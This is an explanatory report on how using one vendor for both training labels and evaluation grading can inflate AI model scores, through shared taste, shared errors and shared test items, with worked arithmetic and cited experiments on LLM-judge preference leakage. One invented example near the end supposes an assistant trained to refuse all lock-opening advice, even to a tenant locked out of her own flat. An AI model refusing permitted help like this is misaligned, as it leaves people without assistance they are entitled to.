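# Keeping AI evaluation graders independent of the vendors who supplied the training labels

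## Who labels the training data, who grades the model, and why is it often the same company?

Developers of AI models buy human judgement at two points. People write and compare answers to train a model, and later people, or other models standing in for them, score its output so that the developer can report how helpful, safe or fair it is. A label vendor is a company that supplies judgements for training, usually through contractors or subcontractors. The trade is large. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Many label vendors also sell grading. When one vendor does both jobs for the same model, the score comes from the same people, or the same rulebook, used to train it, and it is unclear how far to trust that score.

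### From the first label to the final score

Tern, an assistant invented for this example, answers tenants' questions about deposits, repairs and eviction notices. Its developer starts with a general language model that writes fluently but has no settled way of answering a worried tenant, and hires Alder, an invented vendor of training labels.

Alder's workers first write example answers. A tenant asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit because the carpet is worn, and a worker writes the reply a good assistant would give. Each reply is a training label, meaning a judgement, human or machine, from which a model learns. The developer then fine-tunes the model on several thousand of these replies, which means continuing its training on this small, chosen set until its replies resemble the workers'.

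Next, Tern produces two replies to the same question, and a worker marks which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. These records are called preference data. They are popular because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The choice is only relative, though, so the worker still picks one even when both replies are wrong. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies the workers would favour, and then adjusts Tern towards replies with a high predicted score. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF.

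The developer then runs an evaluation, which measures how a model behaves on a set of tasks, to find out how good Tern is. To test helpfulness, raters (human graders) read Tern's replies to a few hundred questions and mark them against a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "gives the deadline for returning a deposit". To test safety, they ask Tern how to get into a neighbour's flat and see whether it refuses. To test for bias, they send the same question under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds and compare the answers.

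Raters are slow and expensive, so developers often give the rubric to a language model and let it do the scoring. Such a model is an LLM judge. Researchers usually check a judge against people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators each labelled 30 model responses for breaches of a rubric, which made 90 distinct items with two people on each. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

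κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the human raters and 0.76 among the human raters, which puts chance agreement at about 54% in both cases. So the judge matched a person nearly as well as another person did. But this kind of check only shows that the judge applies the rubric the way these particular raters do. If Alder had supplied the raters, a judge that passed would largely reproduce Alder's own grading.

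Scoring also needs a reference standard, the set of judgements that count as correct. A statute settles the legal limit for a deposit, but nothing settles the right tone or how strongly to warn a tenant about withholding rent. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that preference data typically has no true label, because different people may legitimately prefer different answers. The raters' verdicts then become the standard, so a different panel can produce a different standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two datasets of human feedback. When they left out the annotators who had answered most inconsistently, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These results show that verdicts can depend on who is on the panel, but they don't measure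 how much vendors differ, because the study sorted annotators by consistency and not by employer.

A training label and an evaluation grade can look exactly alike. Lambert notes that an application may use the same comparison of two answers to train future models, or only to evaluate present ones. According to Fortune (2026), contractors at Mercor grade a model's attempt at a financial memo or a legal brief against a detailed rubric, and the model learns from those grades. For evaluation purposes, a judgement becomes a grade when somebody reports it as a result.

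In an audit, someone who did not build the system examines it against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. An audit is broader than an evaluation because it can cover the company as well as the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for auditors to verify the leading developers' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. An auditor may run new evaluations or inspect the developer's old ones, and both depend on grades that someone has to supply.

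### Where one vendor can come in twice

In the plainest case, one firm sells both training labels and evaluation to the same developer, and most of the well-known vendors could do this. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), an article for a Chinese technology site, lists Mercor, Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI as suppliers of both training data and model evaluation. It also cites a report by the news outlet The Information that developers of foundation models brought in about 91% of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026. Prolific, which recruits people for research and AI work, offers preference data, human evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Labelbox's *Enterprise RLHF for large language models* advertises a single managed service for feedback data and evaluation.

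There is less evidence from the buyers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It does not name the platforms or state whether any one of them did all three for the same model, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. Public records generally make it easy to show that vendors sell both labeling and evaluation, but hard to show that a particular developer bought both from one vendor for the same model.

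Two separate firms can still use the same workers. Longreads quotes a screenwriter, Fowler, who went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, typing rubrics among other tasks. If Tern's developer bought labels from Alder and grades from Alder's rival, it might well be paying the same person for both.

A single firm may even give the same person both labeling and grading work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes a contractor under the pseudonym Katya. Mercor first put her on a project where several hundred people wrote sample questions for a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. A few days after that project abruptly ended, Mercor offered her another job, which seemed to consist of assessing a chatbot's conversations with real users for tone and for how well it followed instructions.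 Managers on the first project had spoken only of "the client", and nobody had told her whose model she was training, so she couldn't know whether she was now grading a model she had helped train. Her assessments may also have been used only for further training, not for evaluation.

The buyer and vendor also agree on written guidelines before the work starts. Lambert describes these as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, and the instructions that OpenAI released for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, are a popular example. Contractors sometimes write scoring guides that, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), are used both to teach models and to evaluate their responses. Sama's *RLHF TRAINING DATA FOR LLM ALIGNMENT* offers "expert annotators trained on your model and evaluation rubric". Suppose Alder's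 guidelines contain a rule that every reply should end by advising the tenant to see a solicitor. If the developer hires a different firm to grade Tern but gives it Alder's guidelines, the new graders receive the same rule, even if they are different people in a different country.

The remaining route is a shared model, which can link labelling and grading even when no people do both. Alder's workers may start from drafts that a language model wrote, and the developer may later pick the same model as its LLM judge. Synthetic training data is now common; Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training data for Opus 5. An LLM judge can also supply training labels directly. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to judge rubric items during training. Two of the researchers then labelled 664 of those items by hand and agreed with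 the model on 89.3% of them. Anyone already running a judge that good would be tempted to use it for the final scores too.

### Why one supplier is convenient

A developer can return to its existing vendor without bad faith, because doing so saves trouble. In Lambert's account, a typical contract for preference data might run for six weeks with a delivery each week, and a smaller one costs about $500,000. The first weeks go largely to calibration, and the developer can expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. The answers that workers compare should also come from the model in training or a closely related one, since preference data collected on other models' answers is less useful. So by the sixth week Alder has people who know tenancy questions, the guidelines and Tern's habits. A new firm would lack that experience, and it might not be available, because vendors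 have more demand than they can staff and book specialist work weeks ahead.

Hiring a second vendor also means negotiating again and showing an unreleased model to another group of outsiders. Secrecy matters in this business, and Advisor Perspectives mentions the hefty non-disclosure agreements that cover contractors' work. HumanSignal's *For Frontier AI Labs* makes the sales case that a developer's researchers are designing data pipelines, "not managing vendors".

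Using the same company for labeling and grading also has a defensible methodological reason. Raters who trained together on one document tend to agree with one another, and high agreement is usually taken as a sign of careful grading, although they would also agree if the document were wrong.

### Three kinds of independence

People who call an evaluation independent may mean any of three things, and the word slides easily from one to another.

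Developer independence means that the grader does not work for the developer or take its direction. Brundage and colleagues are referring to a lack of it when they write of companies "checking their own homework". Tests by an outside body, such as those the UK AI Security Institute ran on Opus 5, are one way to provide it. Vendor independence means that the firm, workers, guidelines and any judge model involved in the grading had no part in producing the training labels. Item independence means that neither the test questions nor close copies of them appeared in the training data, where Tern could have memorised the answers.

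Vendor independence is the kind of independence that gets the least attention. When Scale (2024), itself a label vendor, launched a public ranking of models, it presented itself as a third-party evaluator with private test sets. That description covers developer and item independence, but it doesn't establish who had labelled the ranked models' training data.

An evaluator can have no stake in the result and keep its questions secret, yet still use raters who share the errors in the training labels. Suppose a city's housing office, before recommending the AI model Tern to tenants, pays a testing firm with no ties to the developer. The firm writes 400 new questions and keeps them secret. It finds few available raters who understand tenancy disputes, so it subcontracts the rating to Alder, which sends the same people who wrote Tern's training answers. They learned from Alder's guidelines that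 a landlord may always deduct the cost of repainting from the deposit, but local law forbids this after a long tenancy. When a test question raises the issue, Tern gives the answer it learned, and the raters mark it correct.

Conversely, a score can be of little use even when the graders are independent of the vendor. This would happen if the developer's own lawyers, who produced none of the labels and never saw Alder's guidelines, graded Tern on questions that had accidentally ended up in the training set.

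## How can a shared vendor raise a score without improving the model?

In the housing office's test, Tern gave a wrong answer about repainting and the raters marked it correct, because both had learned the same rule from Alder. A shared vendor can raise a score through shared error like this, through shared taste, when the model picks up a style that the same raters later reward, and through shared items, when the test questions resemble the vendor's training questions. In all three cases, the score can come out too high even when everyone at Alder follows the guidelines and marks honestly.

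### Shared taste

Suppose Alder's workers prefer replies that end by advising the tenant to see a solicitor. When two replies are otherwise equally good, the workers pick the one with that ending 60% of the time. Raters without this preference would pick it 50% of the time.

Training can turn this mild leaning into a fixed habit of the model. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers reply y to reply y′ depends only on the difference between their scores, r(y) and r(y′):

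P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

A 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.41. When the developer trains Tern on these scores, a penalty of strength λ keeps it close to its starting model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the ideal case, where a score advantage Δr multiplies the odds of a reply by e^(Δr/λ). If λ is 0.1 (an assumed value), the score difference above multiplies the odds of the solicitor ending by about 58. If Tern used to add that ending to half of its replies, it would now add it to 98%.

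Suppose Alder's workers compare Tern with an equally good rival that never mentions solicitors. Tern wins about 60% of the comparisons, though its grasp of tenancy law hasn't improved. Raters who didn't favour mentions of solicitors would have split evenly. The extra ten points reflect a real improvement if tenants also like being told to see a solicitor, but only the taste of Alder's workers if most tenants can't afford one.

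Models can learn their labellers' habits, and researchers have measured this in image recognition. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, gives each photograph a single label even when several objects are in view. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had new raters record every label that fitted. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" mostly show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk as well, so a model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71.1% of the time. They had learned which of several correct labels the original procedure tended to choose, which helps a lot on the test but very little elsewhere.

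Raters can also come to share a preference that isn't in the guidelines. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that people who label under sustained strain, for instance after long exposure to violent or distressing material, start to prefer replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally and put off practical advice. A model trained on their labels might then give a tenant with an eviction notice three paragraphs of comfort before telling her the date by which she must answer the court. Graders who work under the same conditions would reward that reply.

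Collecting more labels would not remove the preference. If a fraction f of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of preferring the comforting reply by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the shift is three points, however many labels the developer buys under those conditions. Shared conditions also make a large panel less informative than it looks. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, judgements within a group correlate at 0.1, and the whole panel provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. Setting some judgements aside to check the reward model does not help if they come from the same raters, because those judgements contain the same shift.

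This is still a hypothesis, with a plan for auditing it. The values above are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured the effect in preference data. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from comparing replies. If the hypothesis is right, the shift should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and close to zero on neutral queries such as the repainting question, though it might affect the eviction notice. The hypothesis loses support if raters' preferences stay stable over time after accounting for prompt topic, model version and rubric changes.

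### Shared error

The arithmetic of shared error is simple for yes-or-no questions. Suppose Tern answers 100 questions such as "May the landlord deduct the cost of repainting?", and the grader marks each answer correct when it matches the grader's own. Tern's error rate is m and the grader's is g. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same question at a rate of mg. The covariance c is the difference between the actual rate and mg, so both are wrong at a rate of mg + c.

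They match when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Both are right at a rate of 1 − m − g + mg + c. Adding the two rates gives the score that the grader reports:

agreement = 1 − m − g + 2mg + 2c

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive the same relation in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, writing the rate of joint errors as one term. Suppose Tern is wrong on 20 questions in 100 and the grader on 10, so m = 0.20, g = 0.10 and Tern's true accuracy is 80%.

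| Out of 100 questions | Unrelated errors (c = 0) | Tern has copied every grader error (c = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Only Tern wrong | 18 | 10 |
| Only the grader wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Reported score | 74% | 90% |

The two graders are equally accurate, but the one who shares Tern's errors overstates Tern's accuracy by ten points. The one whose errors are unrelated to Tern's understates it by six, because most of that grader's mistakes fall on questions Tern got right. An independent grader still needs to be accurate, because even a flawless model could score no more than 90% with a grader who is wrong on one question in ten.

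Correcting the ten shared mistakes in Tern would raise its true accuracy from 80% to 90% but lower its score from 90% to 80%, because it would now disagree with the grader on those ten questions as well as on its ten remaining errors. A developer who relied on the score would undo the correction. If the developer instead left Tern alone and replaced Alder's raters with independent ones who were just as careless, the score would drop from 90% to 74%. Only ten of those sixteen points were inflation from the shared mistakes. The other six come from the new raters' own mistakes, and Alder could fairly object to counting them as inflation.

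The algebra in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) implies that the reported score is exactly right when the model shares half of the grader's errors, which here means five questions and falls between the two columns. Tern cannot share more errors than the grader makes, so on yes-or-no questions shared errors can inflate a score by at most g, or two percentage points if the grader is wrong 2% of the time.

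The score alone doesn't show where in this range the model's true accuracy lies. A reported 90% could equally come from a perfect grader and a model that is right 90% of the time. Platanios and colleagues show that if three or more sources of answers are all better than chance and make independent errors, their agreement rates determine each one's error rate exactly. Without independence, infinitely many combinations of error rates fit the same agreement rates, and a shared vendor is a good reason to doubt independence.

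Rankings are distorted most when only one of the models being compared shares the grader's errors. Suppose a rival trained on another vendor's labels is right 88% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the grader's. It would score about 80%, ten points below Tern, even though Tern's true accuracy is eight points lower. If neither model shared the grader's errors, the rival would still score higher, but its lead would shrink from eight points to 6.4. Simulations of medical tests show a similar pattern. In *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was badly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with those of the reference and the other's were not.

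### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers often have to judge a new test against an older one they know is imperfect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a hypothetical example in which a new typhoid test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it catches 80% of the people who have the disease. The usual reference, blood culture, finds only half of the true cases but never gives a false positive. If the two tests miss patients independently, a study comparing them will report the correct sensitivity of 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick, because both tend to miss the same patients, the study will report 96% even though the new test is no better.

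The example also shows how an independent reference can mislead. Storey and colleagues scored the same new test against an independent reference that catches 85% of the sick and clears 85% of the healthy, and the test's apparent sensitivity fell to 51%. With 200 sick people among 1,000, that reference flags 170 of them but also 120 healthy people. The new test correctly clears most of those 120, so it appears to be missing cases.

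Dental AI comes closer to the situation of a model and its label vendor. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of systems that look for disease around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a human reading of the same image that the model saw. If the image doesn't show a lesion, the model and the reader both miss it, which counts as agreement. In one series of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the disease that tissue examination confirmed. Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate that a model with a reported sensitivity of 90% against readers who miss that much would catch about 26% of the disease if it only reproduced their labels.

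Real models may do better or worse than that scenario, and comparing them with the readers' labels can't show which. One commercial product family reached 92.3% against people reading the same images and 47.9% against independent three-dimensional scans. The two studies also differed in their samples and conditions, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the reference standard. Blinding readers to the model's output stops them from copying it, but they and the model still depend on the same image. Similarly, Alder's raters could grade Tern without knowing which model they were looking at and still apply the rule about repainting.

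Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated an extreme case of shared error. The classifier was no better than a coin toss, and the reference it was scored against was wrong 30% of the time, always on cases the classifier also got wrong. The classifier still looked fairly good on a widely used measure. By the formula above, it would agree with the reference on 80% of cases.

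It is also hard to correct the score statistically afterward. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared correction methods that assume the test's errors are independent of the reference's, and all of them performed poorly when the errors were dependent.

### Mistakes in the answer key

In machine learning, the grader is often a file of stored labels, and the same effects appear there. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious examples, then showed each one to five people. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The figure was about 6% for ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as its test set. The confirmed errors were mostly systematic, the kind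 a model can learn.

On the mislabelled examples, larger models scored better than smaller ones against the original wrong labels and worse against the corrected ones. The larger models were better at predicting the labels that the labelling process would produce, including its mistakes, so they shared errors with the test labels even though no shared vendor was involved. The overall rankings stayed the same after correction, but they were fragile. On ImageNet, a 6% rise in the prevalence of mislabelled examples would have put a small network, ResNet-18, ahead of its larger relative, ResNet-50, on the corrected labels.

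Models do not copy every labelling error, however, and they lose marks for the ones they don't copy. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers, all trained with ImageNet labels, on the 50,000 validation images and compared the results with a careful relabelling. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but among the images that all 66 models failed, 61% were. So a test-maker who keeps only the questions that models fail will also keep a higher proportion of wrong labels. If the housing office did this to make its test harder, it might penalise Tern for correct answers.

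The relabelling results hint that both effects operate at once. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new labels raised accuracy by up to 1.2% for supervised models and by 5–6% for multimodal language models, which handle both images and text. We would expect this gap if the supervised models had been benefiting from errors and habits in the old labels that the language models had never learned. This is only an inference, because the new labels also accept several answers for one image, and that alone could help the language models more.

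### Shared items

Alder's writers need realistic questions, so they may reuse a good scenario. A worker who wrote a training question about a worn carpet in Leeds may later write a test question about a worn carpet in Bristol, without intending to cheat. *A Survey of Parameters Associated with the Quality of Benchmarks in NLP* (Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2022) lists the risk that test samples become too easy when they are too similar to training samples.

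Suppose that 160 of the 400 test questions are close variants of questions in Tern's training data. Tern gets 95% of these right and 70% of the unfamiliar ones, which makes 320 correct answers and a score of 80%. Even if all the marks are accurate, the developer would need new questions to discover the 70%. The 80% is still informative, because many real tenants ask about worn carpets, but it is misleading when the developer presents it as Tern's accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

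### Where the effect should vanish and where it should be largest

Shared taste and shared error have little effect when a program can check the answer. A program that adds up rent arrears applies the same rule whatever the style of the answer, and if it makes no mistakes then g is zero, c must be zero too, and the score equals Tern's true accuracy. This protection depends on who wrote the rule. If Alder supplied a wrong deadline for returning deposits, the program will count the days correctly but still reach Alder's wrong date every time. Checking by program doesn't protect against shared items at all, because Tern may have seen the same sums in training.

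Taste, tone and harm are at the opposite end. The ceiling of g applied only because the grader could be wrong, and there is no answer key for how much sympathy a reply should show. A model trained on the raters' own preferences therefore starts with an advantage that has no such ceiling. Harm is a mixed case, since people can check some consequences but will disagree about the rest. Suppose Alder's guidelines treat any advice about opening a locked door as dangerous. Tern learns to refuse all such requests, even from a tenant who has lost her keys and wants to get back into her own flat. Alder's raters mark the refusal as safe, though raters working from different guidelines might well mark it as a failure to help.

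## How large is the effect in experiments?

The error rates in the examples about Tern were assumptions, and experiments can replace some of them with measurements. The most direct experiment would be crossed grading, in which several vendors label the same material, the developer trains one copy of a model on each vendor's labels, and raters from every vendor grade every copy. No experiment of this kind with human vendors appears to have been published. Researchers have instead tested parts of the problem by keeping certain question writers or raters out of the training data, and by using language models in place of vendors.

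### Test questions by unfamiliar writers

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) is the earliest of these experiments and concerns the people who write the questions. It tested BERT, a model that was strong in 2019 but is far smaller than current models, on three datasets written by paid workers. In MNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The other two contain multiple-choice questions, based on scientific facts in OpenBookQA and on everyday knowledge in CommonsenseQA.

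BERT could often recognise who had written a question. One worker had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and BERT identified that worker's questions with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Adding the writer's identifier to each question raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%. Knowing who wrote a science question should help in answering it only if the writer has habits that give the answer away.

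In their main test, Geva and colleagues chose five workers who had written few examples, moved all their work into the test set, and trained BERT on everyone else's. They compared the result with a random split of the same size and repeated this for five different groups of workers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower with unfamiliar workers in all five cases. The 23-point drop comes from a test set of about 44 questions and had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across runs, so the average drop of about 17 points is more reliable. Results on the other datasets were mixed, with changes ranging from a 9.5-point drop to a 6.5-point gain on CommonsenseQA, and from a 4.6-point drop to a 2.5-point gain on MNLI.

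Accuracy might drop on unfamiliar writers only because they wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues took single writers whose work was absent from training and moved 10%, 20% or 30% of their examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size constant. This should have raised accuracy if the drop came from not training on the writer, but changed little if the questions were simply hard. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all of the most productive writers. On MNLI it barely moved, so the differences there seem to come mostly from difficulty. BERT may have depended less on any one person's habits in MNLI because that dataset has more than 400,000 examples by 380 people, compared with 5,457 by 84 people in OpenBookQA.

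This follow-up used the most productive writers, not the small groups that produced the 23-point drop. Each question had an answer key, so nobody had to judge BERT's answers. The experiment measures how much a small model can gain when the same people write its training and test questions, but it doesn't show how raters treat a model they helped to train.

### Raters who supplied no training labels

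*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, comes closer to that question. OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. The contractors wrote example answers, ranked outputs to train the reward model and then graded outputs in the main evaluation. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

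OpenAI also hired held-out raters, who had produced none of the training labels. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labelers who had produced them. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the models weren't simply overfitting to those labelers' preferences.

That is good evidence about individuals but not about vendors, because the held-out raters came from the same vendors as the training labellers. One model also won 85% of the time, with a margin of error of three points, so a few points of favouritism would be hard to detect and couldn't change the verdict. The same favouritism would matter much more between two good assistants of similar quality. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

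A longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) tests how well reward models predict the choices of labellers they weren't trained on. OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by the group left out and 72.4% of choices by the groups they were trained on. So even within one team, whose members had all passed the same screening test, the reward models learned something about particular people that made them 2.8 percentage points more accurate for those people. The difference would presumably be larger between two firms with different guidelines, but this experiment can't show how much larger.

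Human raters from different pools also disagree about models that neither pool is known to have trained, and any estimate of a vendor's influence has to allow for this. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged the same pairs of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where each pool was unanimous, the two pools chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Most of these disagreements cancelled out in the averages. Switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by about two points, and the ranking of six models stayed the same. Jha estimates an 86% probability that shifts of this size would displace at least one model in a ranking of ten.

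Jha also found that three LLM judges agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. One possible reason is that the judges had themselves learned from crowd workers' preferences, which would be the kind of shared label source this report is about. Jha had no records of the judges' training data and couldn't test this.

### Two language models in place of two vendors

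In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for two data companies that also run evaluations. Both models answered the same 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini then trained one copy of a small model, Mistral, on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. The two trained copies, called students, each answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which student's answer was better.

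| Judge | Prefers GPT-4o's student | Prefers Claude's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

The evidence of bias is the 11.6-point difference between the two rows: GPT-4o's student won 50.7% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 39.1% when Claude judged. Both judged the same answers, so quality cannot explain the difference. Neither row is evidence of bias on its own, because nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Claude's 60.9% for its own student would be fair if that student's answers were better that often, and GPT-4o's nearly even split would then be too generous to GPT-4o's student. The difference also doesn't show how much of the bias belongs to each judge, since either could be responsible for all of it.

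Chance is an unlikely explanation, since treating the two sets of verdicts as unrelated samples gives a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 16 points. But any two judges with different tastes will disagree about some pair of models, and in a single experiment that disagreement has an even chance of favouring each judge's own student. One pair of judges therefore can't show whether training caused the pattern.

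Bansal and Maini also converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale many public model rankings use. With GPT-4o as judge, GPT-4o's student led by 7 points. With Claude as judge, Claude's student led by 81 points, which corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons. Changing only the judge from GPT-4o to Claude lowered the rating of GPT-4o's student by 44 points, while developers and their followers publicly celebrate leads of 5 to 20 points.

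Bansal and Maini consider this a mild case because the simulated companies act in good faith and share no test questions with their customers. It may be a severe case in another respect, because a single language model answers in a fairly uniform style, whereas the habits of a vendor's many workers partly cancel out. The simulation shows that the mechanism works, but 11.6 points is not an estimate for Alder or any real vendor.

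### Preference leakage

The same pattern has since appeared with more judges. In *Preference Leakage* (2025, revised 2026), Li, Sun and colleagues gave that name to the higher score an LLM judge awards a student model because the judge is related to the model that produced the student's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students in pairs on two sets of test questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

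Their preference leakage score is a relative measure. Let a be a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and b its win rate when the other student's teacher is the judge. The score first takes the distance between a and the average of the two rates, as a fraction of that average:

(a − (a + b)/2) / ((a + b)/2) = (a − b) / (a + b)

It then averages this fraction over the two students. In one case, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge and 36.8% when Gemini was, which gives 19.9%. Gemini's student won 63.2% when Gemini was the judge and 44.9% when GPT-4o was, which gives 16.9%. The average is 18.4%.

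The raw gap in this case was 18.3 percentage points, almost the same as the leakage score, but only because the students were closely matched. Suppose a much weaker student wins 30% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 10% when the other teacher is, with no ties. The raw gap is 20 points, but the leakage score is 31%. A leakage score of 23.6% therefore does not mean that a student gained 23.6 points.

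Bansal and Maini's measure of self-bias uses the same fraction, so the score can be compared with the results of their simulation. Self-bias there was 12.9% for GPT-4o's student and 10.5% for Claude's, an average of 11.7%. Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the source of Bansal and Maini's questions, the GPT-4o and Claude pair scored 8.6% with Mistral as the student and 10.4% with Qwen. The two teams therefore got similar results with different training prompts.

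Leakage weakened as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers. These scores are for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training answers | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Judge had trained that model, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Judge had trained that model, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
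| Same family and series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the two middle rows, a student wrote the training answers for a second student, and the original teacher still favoured the second student. A vendor whose workers start from a model's drafts could similarly pass on that model's habits. The last row is harder to interpret because its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are older and weaker, and a judge that makes more random mistakes will also show less favouritism.

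The training method mattered at least as much. The average score was 23.6% when the student learned to imitate the teacher's answers, and 5.2% when it learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of existing answers (direct preference optimisation). When the student saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt, with no training, the score was −2.7%. If human labels behave the same way, Alder's influence on Tern would come mostly from the replies its workers wrote, and less from the comparisons they marked. But this was one experiment with one preference method, and it doesn't cover cases where a developer optimises hard against preference data.

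Some pairs of judges showed almost no leakage. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the average was −0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen, and neither Arena-Hard result differed significantly from zero. The other two original pairs, both including Gemini, scored between 16.4% and 27.9%. A score near zero means that the two judges gave each student similar win rates. Both may have been fair, or they may have shared the same preferences, in which case replacing one with the other would add little independence. Li and colleagues also had three people judge 100 of the questions. Compared with those human judgments, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least.

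### Style as the carrier

Judges seem to favour their students largely because of how the answers look. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers, changing the style, format or wording but keeping the meaning. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, changing the style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing the format cut it to 9.8%. For students of Llama and Gemini, either change cut the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Much of the preference remained, so either the rewriting was incomplete or the judges also responded to something in the content.

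The effect did not require the judges to recognize their own students' answers. When asked whether an answer came from their own student, they did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier that Li and colleagues trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was right 82.4% of the time, which shows that the answers did contain traces of which student wrote them.

Leakage was also smallest on mathematics, where answers can be checked, and larger on writing and programming, as would be expected if it came from shared taste. Smaller student models generally showed more leakage than larger ones, whereas on ImageNet the larger networks had been better at reproducing wrong labels. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up surface features that recur in the training answers, such as format.

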